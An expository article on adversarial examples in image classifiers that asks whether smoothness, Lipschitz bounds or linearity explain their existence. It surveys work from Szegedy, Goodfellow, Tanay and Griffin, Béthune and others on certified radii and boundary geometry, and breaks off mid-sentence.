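# Smooth classifiers and adversarial examples: does smoothness rule out adversarial directions?

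## Smoothness, Lipschitz bounds and adversarial examples defined

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier mislabels even though it is very close to a correctly labelled input of the same true class. Most of the research concerns images, where changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see can make a neural network switch from the correct label to "ostrich". A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic, whose coefficients, or "weights", come from training on labelled examples. For more than a decade, researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial examples exist because networks are not smooth enough, or whether any smooth classifier must have them. The answer depends a good deal on what "smooth" means and what counts as an adversarial example.

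The dispute goes back to 2013. Security researchers around Battista Biggio had shown that small malicious changes could get inputs past support vector machines and neural networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that most computer vision researchers took for granted, which they called a smoothness prior. It holds that every image within some small radius of a training image gets a high probability of the correct class. This assumes that imperceptible changes do not normally alter what a picture shows, and that a well-trained network will still classify the changed picture correctly. They accepted the first claim but found the second to be false. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched numerically for the smallest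 change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found a visually near-identical adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied, including AlexNet, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

Random changes do much less harm. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy to 0% with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Because of this contrast, people call a direction in input space adversarial if a small step along it changes the label, while steps of the same size in random directions almost never do.

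Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold" for deep networks (kernel methods are an older family of classifiers). On this reading, the networks lack smoothness, and the remedy is to make them smoother. In the same paper, they computed layer-by-layer bounds on how strongly AlexNet can amplify a change in its input, and proposed penalising those bounds during training.

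Within a year, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, offered a second reading, calling adversarial examples "universal and unavoidable by their definition" because one can always construct some noise that makes a model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the vulnerability mainly to the networks' "linear nature", and a linear function is about as smooth as a function can be. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the vulnerability to differentiability, because training uses gradients to adjust the weights and an attacker can use gradients to adjust the pixels. Attackers do find adversarial examples this way, but differentiability cannot be what makes them exist. Decision trees and random forests have no useful gradient, and Wang,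 Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, list successful attacks on those too.

Smoothness means something different in each of the two readings, so they are not the opposites they appear to be. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) calls neural network smoothness "a broad, vague, catch all term".

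### Scores and labels

A network that sorts images into C classes computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The score function F maps an image x to its C scores, and the classifier is $f(x) = \arg\max_i F_i(x)$. The margin at x is the highest score minus the second highest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

The score function of an ordinary network is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the input produce arbitrarily small changes in the scores. The classifier itself outputs a label, and it is discontinuous unless it gives every input the same label. Suppose a classifier f gives label A at one input and label B at another. The label must switch somewhere on the straight line between them, so the line contains pairs of points that are arbitrarily close together but have different labels. A Lipschitz bound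 would require a fixed number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the distance between two different labels is 1, then a pair of differently labelled points a distance δ apart requires 1 ≤ Lδ, which fails for any finite L when δ is small enough. Brau and colleagues also conclude that no classifier can be Lipschitz in the strict sense unless it is constant, and people who speak of a "Lipschitz classifier" mean that its score function is Lipschitz.

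The argument needs the input space to be connected, so that one can get from the first input to the second without leaving it. If the only possible inputs were the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, a classifier could give label A to the first interval and B to the second, and it would be Lipschitz with constant 1. (Stored images have only 256 brightness levels per pixel and so strictly form a grid. The score function makes sense for all the values in between, and the theory works with those.)

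Some early descriptions of the problem conflate F and f. Szegedy and colleagues call the mappings that networks learn "fairly discontinuous" in their abstract, although the finite bounds later in the paper imply that AlexNet's scores are continuous. *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples*, AI Village's introduction for security hackers, describes it as alarming that systems continuous by construction show "discontinuous behavior". But every classifier that uses more than one label has jumps, even a perfect one. Adversarial examples are a problem because the jump is so close to ordinary images, where the true class does not change.

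### Five properties that go by the name of smoothness

All of these properties belong to the score function, and functions of a single variable are enough to tell them apart.

Continuity is the weakest of these conditions. It guarantees that the output change can be kept below any chosen amount by making the input change small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. For example, the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1. Keeping its output within 0.01 of its value at 0 requires an input below 0.0001, and keeping it within 0.001 requires an input below 0.000001. The ratio of output change to input change grows without limit near 0.

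The global Lipschitz constant supplies the missing figure. It is the smallest L such that

$$|F(x) - F(y)| \le L\,|x - y| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The function 3x has Lipschitz constant L = 3, and the absolute value of x has L = 1 despite its corner at 0. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that for a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), L equals the largest size of the gradient, which in one variable is the steepest slope. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is common in neural networks, is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so L = 1/4. Luo and colleagues found it given as 1 in earlier work.

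A local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity computed only within a small region around a given input. For x², it is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 22 on the interval from 9 to 11. The function has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line.

Gradient smoothness, or low curvature, limits how fast the slope changes: $|F'(x) - F'(y)| \le \beta\,|x - y|$ for some number β. The function 1000x has a slope of 1000, yet it satisfies this with β = 0 because its slope never changes.

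Mathematicians often call a function smooth if it has derivatives of every order. The sigmoid is smooth in this sense, and so is the sigmoid of 4000x, which rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as x goes from about −0.00115 to 0.00115. Its Lipschitz constant is 4000/4, or 1000.

| Function | Global Lipschitz constant | β (limit on change of slope) | Infinitely differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| square root of x, from 0 to 1 | none | none | no |
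| absolute value of x | 1 | none | no |
| x² | none | 2 | yes |
| 1000x | 1000 | 0 | yes |
| sigmoid of x | 1/4 | about 0.1 | yes |
| sigmoid of 4000x | 1000 | about 1.5 million | yes |

Neither low curvature nor infinite differentiability implies a small Lipschitz constant. A small local constant does not imply a small global one either. For example, the sigmoid of 4000x is nearly flat between x = 1 and x = 2 but has slope 1000 at x = 0. Conversely, a function with a small Lipschitz constant need not be smooth. The absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at 0.

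Having a finite Lipschitz constant is also a weak property. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has one, leaving aside attention layers, which let a network weigh parts of its input against each other. Robustness depends on how large the constant L is relative to the margin, because the margin divided by L gives, up to a factor that depends on the distance measure, a radius within which the label cannot change.

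Distinguishing L from β removes the apparent contradiction between the 2013 and 2014 accounts. Szegedy and colleagues wanted a small L, while Goodfellow and colleagues were worried about linear functions, which have β = 0 but can have any L. A network could therefore have a very small β and still be fragile because its L is large.

All of these properties concern changes in the input. Smoothness in a network's weights is a different property, which describes how much the output or the training error changes when the weights change.

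### Measuring small changes

An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the distance between two such points can be measured in more than one way. The l2 norm of a change r is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |r_i|$. Turning one pixel of an MNIST image from black to white has size 1 in both norms. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in l∞ and 2.8 in l2, since the square root of 784 is 28. Szegedy and colleagues report the root mean square change per pixel, so their distortion of 0.058 is an l2 distance of about 1.6.

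A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm too. For example, a score might add up all 784 pixel values and divide by 28. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 raises this score by 2.8. The input also moves 2.8 in l2, and the Lipschitz constant in that norm is 1. In l∞ the input moves only 0.1, so the score moves 28 times as far, and the constant is 28. The gap widens with more pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing* uses this arithmetic in its linear explanation of adversarial examples. Even if no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, the total effect on a linear score can still grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score.

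Results proved in one norm therefore become weaker, sometimes much weaker, when converted to the other. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) warns that the choice of norm can dramatically affect what one can prove about the existence of adversarial examples.

### A changed label or a wrong one

Definitions of an adversarial example also vary. Let h(x) be the label that the classifier gives to x, c(x) the true class of x, and x′ a point near x. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions by what they compare h(x′) with. Szegedy and colleagues compare it with h(x), so x′ is adversarial if the classifier's label changes. Work on robust training usually compares it with c(x), the true class of the original input. Diochnos and colleagues recommend c(x′), the true class of the perturbed input, so that x′ is adversarial only if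 the classifier is wrong there.

The three definitions agree when the classifier is right at x and no nearby point has a different true class. Both conditions hold for an invisible change to a correctly labelled photograph. When either condition fails, the choice of definition can reverse the result.

Diochnos and colleagues show this with a simple classifier. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the true class is "yes" exactly when k particular bits are all 1. Suppose the classifier has learned this rule perfectly, so that h = c. If an adversarial example only needs a changed label, the attacker's task depends on the original answer. When the answer is "yes", which happens with probability $2^{-k}$, flipping any one of the k bits to 0 changes it. When the answer is "no", the attacker must turn every 0 among the k bits into a 1, and a random string has k/2 of those on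 average. The attacker therefore flips $k/2 + 2^{-k}$ bits on average, or about 5 when k = 10, however long the string is. If the label must be wrong, no number of flips suffices, because a perfect classifier is never wrong, and Diochnos and colleagues record its robustness as infinite.

The same classifier thus has adversarial examples five bits away under one definition and none under the other. Under the first definition, every classifier that uses more than one label provably has adversarial examples at some distance, but under the second a perfect classifier has none. The best classifier can also depend on the definition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers an attacker who may move the input anywhere. The best classifier outputs one constant label if it must keep giving the original input's class, but matches the true labels everywhere if it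 must be correct wherever the input ends up. The constant classifier is useless, even though its Lipschitz constant of 0 makes it as smooth as possible.

Gu and Rigazio's claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable by definition holds in the first sense, but only because that sense sets no limit on distance. One can gradually blend the pixels of any image into those of an image with a different label, and the label has to change somewhere along the way. Gu and Rigazio recognized this and said the real question is how much noise it takes to change the label. They trained their networks with a smoothness penalty to raise that amount. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* calls the question in its title ill-posed for a related reason: the limits on robustness depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the metric.

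A practical drawback of comparing with the true class of x′ is that someone has to know that class. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) also prefers this definition, but acknowledges that the alternative requires only the classifier and the correct label of the original input, which a test set supplies. Wang and colleagues include in their definition an "oracle" that must assign x and x′ to the same class. For malicious PDF files, the oracle can be a virtual machine that opens the file and monitors what happens. For photographs, it is a person, and no program can check the condition exactly. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using artificial data whose true label depends on one known direction in input space, so the changes that preserve the label are exactly those at right angles to that direction.

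For images, researchers usually fix a radius and assume that the true class doesn't change within it. This assumption becomes less reliable as the radius grows. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an MNIST network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. Its accuracy held up until the permitted l2 distance reached about 4, by which point the attack was erasing part of the loop of a 9 to leave what a person would also label a 7 or a 4. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) criticizes the distances now conventional in the literature as well beyond what is imperceptible, and therefore considers only small ones.

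## What follows from the definitions alone

We can partly answer whether adversarial examples are unavoidable from the definitions of continuity and the Lipschitz constant, without training a network.

### Where the boundary lies

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and let G(x) be A's score minus B's score. The label switches somewhere on the straight line between two differently labelled inputs, and a continuous G is zero at the switch. With more than two classes, some other class ties with A at the point on the line where the label stops being A. So every classifier that has continuous scores and outputs at least two labels has a decision boundary, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a label change.

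This argument does not show that real data lies near the boundary. For example, the data might be numbers, with class A filling the interval from 0 to 1 and class B the interval from 2 to 3. The score 1.5 − x is positive on A and negative on B, and every data point is at least 0.5 away from its boundary at 1.5. The score 1.001 − x also labels all the data correctly, but its boundary is 0.001 away from the data point 1. Both scores are infinitely differentiable and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01 can change the labels of some data points under 1.001 − x, but none under 1.5 − x.

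The definitions set an upper limit on robustness. Suppose two inputs a distance D apart have different labels, and the label is constant within a radius r of one and a radius s of the other. These two balls cannot overlap, since no input has two labels. Therefore r + s ≤ D, and at least one of the inputs is within D/2 of a label change. For photographs this limit is very loose. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical l2 distance between two ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels at about 130. If two such pictures have different labels, the limit guarantees a label change within 65 of at least one of them. A change of 65 shifts the colour values by a root mean square of about 43 of their 256 levels, while shifting every value by a single level is a distance of only 1.5. Some pairs of differently labelled photographs are closer together than 130 and give a tighter limit, but how close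 they are depends on the data.

Continuity rules out an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare yet dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, construct a discontinuous classifier that fits this description. It is meant to tell positive from negative numbers, and it assigns + to positive irrationals and negative rationals, and − to negative irrationals and positive rationals. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier almost never errs, yet there are misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to every input.

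If a classifier's scores are continuous, every input off the decision boundary has a ball around it in which the label doesn't change. When the margin at x is positive, every score changes by less than half the margin within some ball around x, so the label stays the same. Continuity doesn't determine how large this ball is, but a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on its radius.

### The certified radius

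Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the score function in the l2 norm, and suppose class A has the highest score at x. A change δ in the input changes A's score by some amount a and a rival class's score by some amount b. These are two components of the change in F, so the definition of L gives

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \le L\,|\delta|.$$

A's lead over the rival changes by a − b, which is at worst a loss of |a| + |b|. For any two numbers, |a| + |b| is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, so the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,|\delta|$. Every rival trails by at least the margin, and the label therefore cannot change as long as

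$$|\delta| < \frac{\text{margin}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably stays the same. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the formula in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. In the worst case, the margin closes when A's score falls by 0.25 and the rival's rises by 0.25. This moves the scores a distance of √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354, and with L = 1 the input must have moved at least as far.

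The factor √2 applies to the l2 norm. Brau and colleagues give a general version for score functions whose constant L measures both input and output in the same lp norm. In l∞, both scores can change by L|δ| in opposite directions, so the factor is 2 and the radius in the example is 0.25. In the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the changes in the two scores total at most L|δ|, so the factor is 1 and the radius is 0.5. With only two classes, one can drop the factor and divide |G(x)| by the Lipschitz constant of G itself. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does the same for many classes, dividing each score difference by its own Lipschitz constant and taking the smallest result. The resulting radius is never smaller than the one from the formula with √2.

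A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the formula proves that it will give slightly altered versions the same label. Brau and colleagues add that a classifier can be robust without being certifiable, meaning that it is hard to fool but nobody can prove it. A classifier can also be certifiable without being robust. For example, the distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is easy to compute but may be tiny.

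A small certified radius also does not show that an adversarial example is close. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a median certified radius of 0.012 for an ordinary small network on 28-by-28-pixel images. They then attacked the network with DeepFool, a program that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The median change it needed was 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of the gap came from their upper bound on L, which was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, though the true constant may be somewhat above that gradient, and a better attack might need less than 0.97. The gap was much smaller when they trained the network for large certified radii. The attack then needed a change only 1.72 times the certified radius at the median.

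Proving that an adversarial example lies nearby requires an inequality in the opposite direction. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the score can fall, whereas an adversarial example requires the score to fall fast enough in some direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) explicitly assumes that the size of the score at x bounds the distance from x to an input with the other label. The paper then derives an upper limit on robustness that depends on the classifier's error rate and on how far apart its average scores for the two classes are. Neither continuity nor a Lipschitz bound implies the assumption. A linear score satisfies it, since the distance from x to the boundary is exactly the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, but that distance can be large or small.

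### Why the Lipschitz constant alone is uninformative

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant multiplies L by the same constant but doesn't move the decision boundary. Suppose a network has L = 1000 and a margin of 500 at some photograph. Dividing its scores by 1000 produces a network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.5. The certified radius is 0.354 in both cases. Both networks also give the same label to every input, so they have the same adversarial examples. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this argument against the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are weaker classifiers than ordinary ones. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its L yields a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and robustness.

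Rescaling a network's scores does change how confident it appears. Networks usually convert scores into probabilities, and with two classes the leading class's probability is the sigmoid of its margin. A margin of 0.5 gives a probability of 62%, and a margin of 500 gives practically 100%. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards high probabilities for the correct class, so it also rewards large scores.

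Béthune and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a training set of two inputs, −1 and 1, whose labels are also −1 and 1. With the score Wx, the boundary is at 0 for every positive W, at distance 1 from both inputs. But the cross-entropy is 0.31 at W = 1 and 0.00005 at W = 10, and it never reaches zero, so training that keeps reducing it must keep increasing W, which is also the Lipschitz constant L. They also prove in general that if an unconstrained network's cross-entropy goes to zero on a training set with at least two labels, L goes to infinity. When they trained a network on MNIST for 25 passes through the data, the spectral norm of its weights (the most the weights can stretch a vector) grew fivefold while accuracy on held-out digits stayed at about 99%. So a large L may only reflect the training objective. For the same reason, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization*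 warns that training for a larger margin between scores does not necessarily increase the distance between inputs and the boundary.

Dividing by L still leaves open how steep the rescaled score is near the data. One can remove that uncertainty too, by replacing the score with the signed distance to the boundary. Let s(x) be the l2 distance from x to the nearest boundary point, with a plus sign where the classifier's label is A and a minus sign where it is B. This function gives the same labels as the original score. It is also 1-Lipschitz, as one can check in two cases:

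- If x and y have the same label, the boundary point nearest to y is at most |x − y| farther from x than from y. The distance to the boundary therefore changes by at most |x − y| between them.
- If x and y have different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. Their two distances to the boundary then add up to at most |x − y|, and that sum is the difference between s(x) and s(y).

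Béthune and colleagues prove this for any two-class classifier whose classes form closed sets. They extend the result to more classes by setting the score of the input's own class to the input's distance from the boundary and all other scores to zero.

A 1-Lipschitz score is therefore no evidence of robustness. Suppose a network has an adversarial example within 0.001 of every photograph in a collection. The signed distance s to its boundary has L = 1 and exactly the same adversarial examples. The fragility is visible only in the values of s at the photographs, which are all at most 0.001 in absolute value. If another network's boundary is at least 5 away from every photograph, its signed distance also has L = 1.

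According to Béthune and colleagues, the Lipschitz constraint limits the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve made by repeatedly adding smaller triangular spikes, in this case four times. Another of their 1-Lipschitz networks reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after they replaced the labels with random ones. Random labels are unrelated to what the pictures show, so the network had to separate individual images.

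A jagged boundary is compatible with a 1-Lipschitz score, and it limits robustness only if many real cases lie close to it. A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suspects that many real categories, such as profitable business plans, have no smooth boundary, and that robust classifiers for them may therefore be impossible. The reader also argues that many cases do lie close to the boundary, because a tiny change to a business plan can sometimes completely change the outcome. Definitions of smoothness can't settle whether this is true of business plans.

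### A linear score with 150,528 inputs

The linear explanation of adversarial examples begins with a score that is smooth in every sense. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of d = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Consider the score

$$G(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = +\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\ \text{or}\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

and let the label be A where G is positive and B where it is negative. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the Lipschitz constant in l2 is 1. The slope never changes, so β = 0, and G has derivatives of every order.

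Now change every value by 1/255, which is one brightness level. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up, and the score rises by

$$d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \cdot \frac{1}{255} = \frac{\sqrt d}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel. The total then has a standard deviation of 1/255, so the score typically moves by about 0.004. The matching pattern moves the score about 388 times as far, which is the square root of 150,528. Moving the score by 1.52 with random signs would typically require changing every value by 1.52, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The weights therefore define an adversarial direction whenever the score at an image is small enough for a change of 1.52 to change the predicted class.

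The change to the input has an l2 length of 1.52, and the score also moves by 1.52, the most that a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 allows. In l∞, the same change has size 1/255, and the score's Lipschitz constant is 388.

Goodfellow and colleagues use the cancellation to explain why training on noisy images gives little protection. Random noise has an expected effect of zero on any fixed weighted sum, so it rarely exposes the network to a difficult input. Networks trained on MNIST images with random noise in each pixel still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

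Whether a shift of 1.52 changes a label depends on the scores of actual images. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to what the images show, an image's score is a sum of 150,528 terms that mostly cancel. For a uniformly grey image with values of 0.5, the score typically has a size of about 0.5, so shifting every value by one level can flip the label. Now consider a classifier with all positive weights that separates bright pictures, with an average value of 0.75, from dark ones, with an average of 0.25. If the threshold is at an average of 0.5, a bright picture scores 388 × 0.25, or 97. The attacker has to shift every value by 64 levels to reach the boundary, and by then the picture is halfway between bright and dark. Only the first classifier is fragile, although both are linear with L = 1, β = 0 and the same number of inputs.

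### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and the classifier with unrelated signs confirms this. They also make the stronger claim that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Tanay and Griffin reject the stronger claim with an example much like the bright and dark pictures. They generated images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class. It separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left half and nearly equal weights on the right. Following the gradient from a black-sided image turns the right half grey at the boundary and then white, at which point a person would also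 assign the image to the other class. This classifier is linear and takes 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin admit that the example is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a condition is sufficient.

They also object to the argument from dimension. The effect of a perturbation on a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but the score grows at the same rate if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They tested this by training two linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, one on the original 28-by-28-pixel images and one on copies enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Per pixel, that is about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have about 50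 times as many pixels.

The result is correct but covers only one way of adding dimensions. Enlarging an image adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so the class signal grows along with the perturbation. For the bright and dark pictures, four times as many pixels doubles both the score of 97 and the shift of 1.52. But for the classifier with signs unrelated to the image, the score for a grey image stays near 0.5 however many pixels there are, while the attacker's shift keeps growing. Adding dimensions therefore produces adversarial examples only when the attacker's total effect grows faster than the margin. The factor √d compares the worst direction with a random one and doesn't determine the margin.

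Goodfellow and colleagues support the linear explanation with results from shallow linear models on MNIST. Changing each pixel by 0.25 gave one such model an error rate of 99.9%. Another objection, from Tanay and Griffin, is that anyone can see these changes, whereas deep networks fail on changes that nobody can see. They add that the perturbations for 3s and 7s look meaningful, since they resemble the average 3 minus the average 7.

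The models in this comparison differ in task as well as type, because the linear models classified digits and the deep networks classified photographs. The small digit network that Szegedy and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy is a somewhat fairer comparison. Its inputs were distorted by an average of 0.058 per pixel, about a third of what Tanay and Griffin needed against their linear classifier. The tasks still differ, since the network had to recognise ten digits and the linear classifier only two, but the figures don't support the idea that linearity makes a model especially fragile.

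Tanay and Griffin propose an alternative called boundary tilting. Real data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly within that part and still lie close to the data in directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, suppose in two dimensions that class A is the point (1, 0) and class B is the point (−1, 0), so the second coordinate is always zero. The score $x_1 + k x_2$ classifies both points correctly for every k. Each point's distance from the boundary is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which is 1 for k = 0, about 0.1 for k = 10 and about 0.01 for k = 100. When k is large, an attacker can change the classification by slightly changing the second coordinate, which never varies in the training data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, illustrates the same geometry with two linear classifiers that agree on every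 point of a line of data but have different boundaries away from it.

For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-average classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. In the example, the nearest-average classifier has k = 0, and k = 10 corresponds to a tilt of 84 degrees. They find that strong regularisation, a heavy penalty on large weights during training, brings a support vector machine close to the nearest-average classifier. With weak regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit peculiarities of the training set, and stronger adversarial examples appear.

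Boundary tilting is compatible with the arithmetic of the linear explanation, but adds that whether a linear classifier is fragile depends on how its weights are oriented relative to the data. Every score in the example has β = 0, and dividing each by $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ gives it L = 1, so no measure of smoothness distinguishes the robust classifiers from the fragile ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues do not think that neural networks must be fragile. They point out that a network with enough units in one hidden layer can approximate any function, including functions that resist adversarial changes, and they blame the fragility on ordinary training, which does not require the network to learn such a function. Their explanation of real networks depends on the further premise that trained networks behave almost linearly, which does not follow from any definition.

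### Mapping many dimensions to few

Badger, in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023), derives adversarial examples from topology. A classifier maps a space with many dimensions, such as images, to a space with few, such as ten class scores. No continuous function can map a space one-to-one onto a space of a different dimension. For example, removing one interior point cuts a line in two but leaves a square in one piece, so no such function exists between them. Badger then argues that trained classifiers are "effectively injective", meaning that they never give two inputs in a dataset the same scores. He checked this on four standard image collections by computing the smallest distance between the outputs of any two images, and it was always above zero. In his view, such networks approximate one-to-one functions between spaces of different dimension. Because those functions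 are discontinuous, the networks become "approximately discontinuous", which produces adversarial examples.

The argument fails at the step from a dataset to the whole space. The theorem concerns functions that are one-to-one on a continuous region, which is a far stronger property than being one-to-one on a finite set of images. For example, the function $x_1 + \sqrt{2}\,x_2$ maps two pixel values to one number. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, there are 65,536 possible pairs, and the function gives each a different value because √2 is irrational. Yet the function is linear, with a Lipschitz constant of √3, or about 1.73, so it has nothing resembling a discontinuity. Badger acknowledges that networks are continuous and are not one-to-one on all possible inputs, so the theorem does not apply to them. Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images also contradict the conclusion, since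 their classifier maps 10,000 dimensions to one number and has no adversarial examples.

Badger also ran experiments, mainly on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. He measured how far the output moves after a small step along the signs of the loss gradient and divided that by how far it moves after a small random step. At a true discontinuity, this ratio should grow without limit as the steps shrink. He found larger ratios in autoencoders with narrower middle layers and took them as a sign of approximate discontinuity.

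But large ratios also occur in continuous functions. The linear score with 150,528 inputs has a ratio of about 388 at every step size. Discarding dimensions also raises the ratio. If a linear map keeps one dimension in 16 and discards the rest, a random step shrinks to about a quarter of its length, while a step within the dimensions it keeps stays the same length, so the ratio is about 4.

Another of his results suggests that dimension isn't the cause. He tested a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network tries to recognise them as fakes. The ratio rose steeply in the trained generator but very little in the same generator before training. Training didn't change the number of dimensions at any layer, so any topological obstacle would have been there from the start. Badger attributes the change to the training procedure. The experiments may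 help show how training and narrow layers affect sensitivity, but they don't support the claim that dimension forces adversarial examples to exist.

### Differentiability and the search for adversarial examples

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* attributes adversarial examples to differentiability because attackers can follow gradients. This explains how attackers find adversarial examples, but not why the examples exist.

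Whether an adversarial example exists depends only on which label the classifier gives each input. Suppose a company hides its network's scores and releases only the labels. The output is then constant on each side of the boundary, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it doesn't exist. An attacker can no longer follow the gradient of what the company releases, but every adversarial example remains. Several proposed defences similarly worked by making gradients useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner defeated one of the best known, defensive distillation, with a better attack.

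Differentiability doesn't create adversarial examples either. The signed distance s(x) to a boundary has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, pointing directly away from or towards the nearest boundary point. As Béthune and colleagues note, a single gradient step of length |s(x)| is then enough to reach the boundary, so the attacker's search is as easy as it can be. But the boundary may be far from all the data, and then the classifier is very hard to attack because that step has to be large. They also show that, among 1-Lipschitz scores with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance to the ideal classifier's boundary offers the largest certificates, although nobody can construct it in practice because the ideal classifier is unknown.

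The essay's own evidence also counts against blaming differentiability. It describes work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained image classifiers to resist changes of l2 size up to 10. They then used gradients to look for changes of size up to 30 that would alter the classifiers' labels. These changes altered people's judgements too, when people saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of size 30 had no effect on people at all. The classifiers were as differentiable as any others, and gradients still led to label changes, but many of the resulting images no longer looked like the original class to people either. By its end, the essay explains adversarial examples mostly by "non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry", and considers better training a plausible remedy. (Non-robust features are patterns that help to predict the label but that small pixel changes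 can reverse.)

Differentiability greatly reduces the computation an attack needs. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to calculate gradients during training, needs only one backward pass through the network to calculate how each of the 150,528 colour values affects the score. An attacker who can see the scores but cannot calculate gradients can estimate the same effects by changing one value at a time and recording the change in the score, which takes about 150,000 runs of the network for each step of the attack.

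## Theorems on networks that behave almost linearly

A proof that an adversarial example exists has to show that the score falls steeply from its value at x and keeps falling until it reaches zero. Smoothness, in the form of low curvature, helps the attacker in such proofs because a slope that hardly changes cannot level off before the boundary. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) express this as a condition on the gradient and prove that many networks with random weights meet it.

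### The gradient-step condition

Let G(x) again be class A's score minus class B's, and suppose it is positive at x. The gradient ∇G(x) points in the direction in which G rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. If the gradient never changed, a step straight against it would reach the boundary after a distance of

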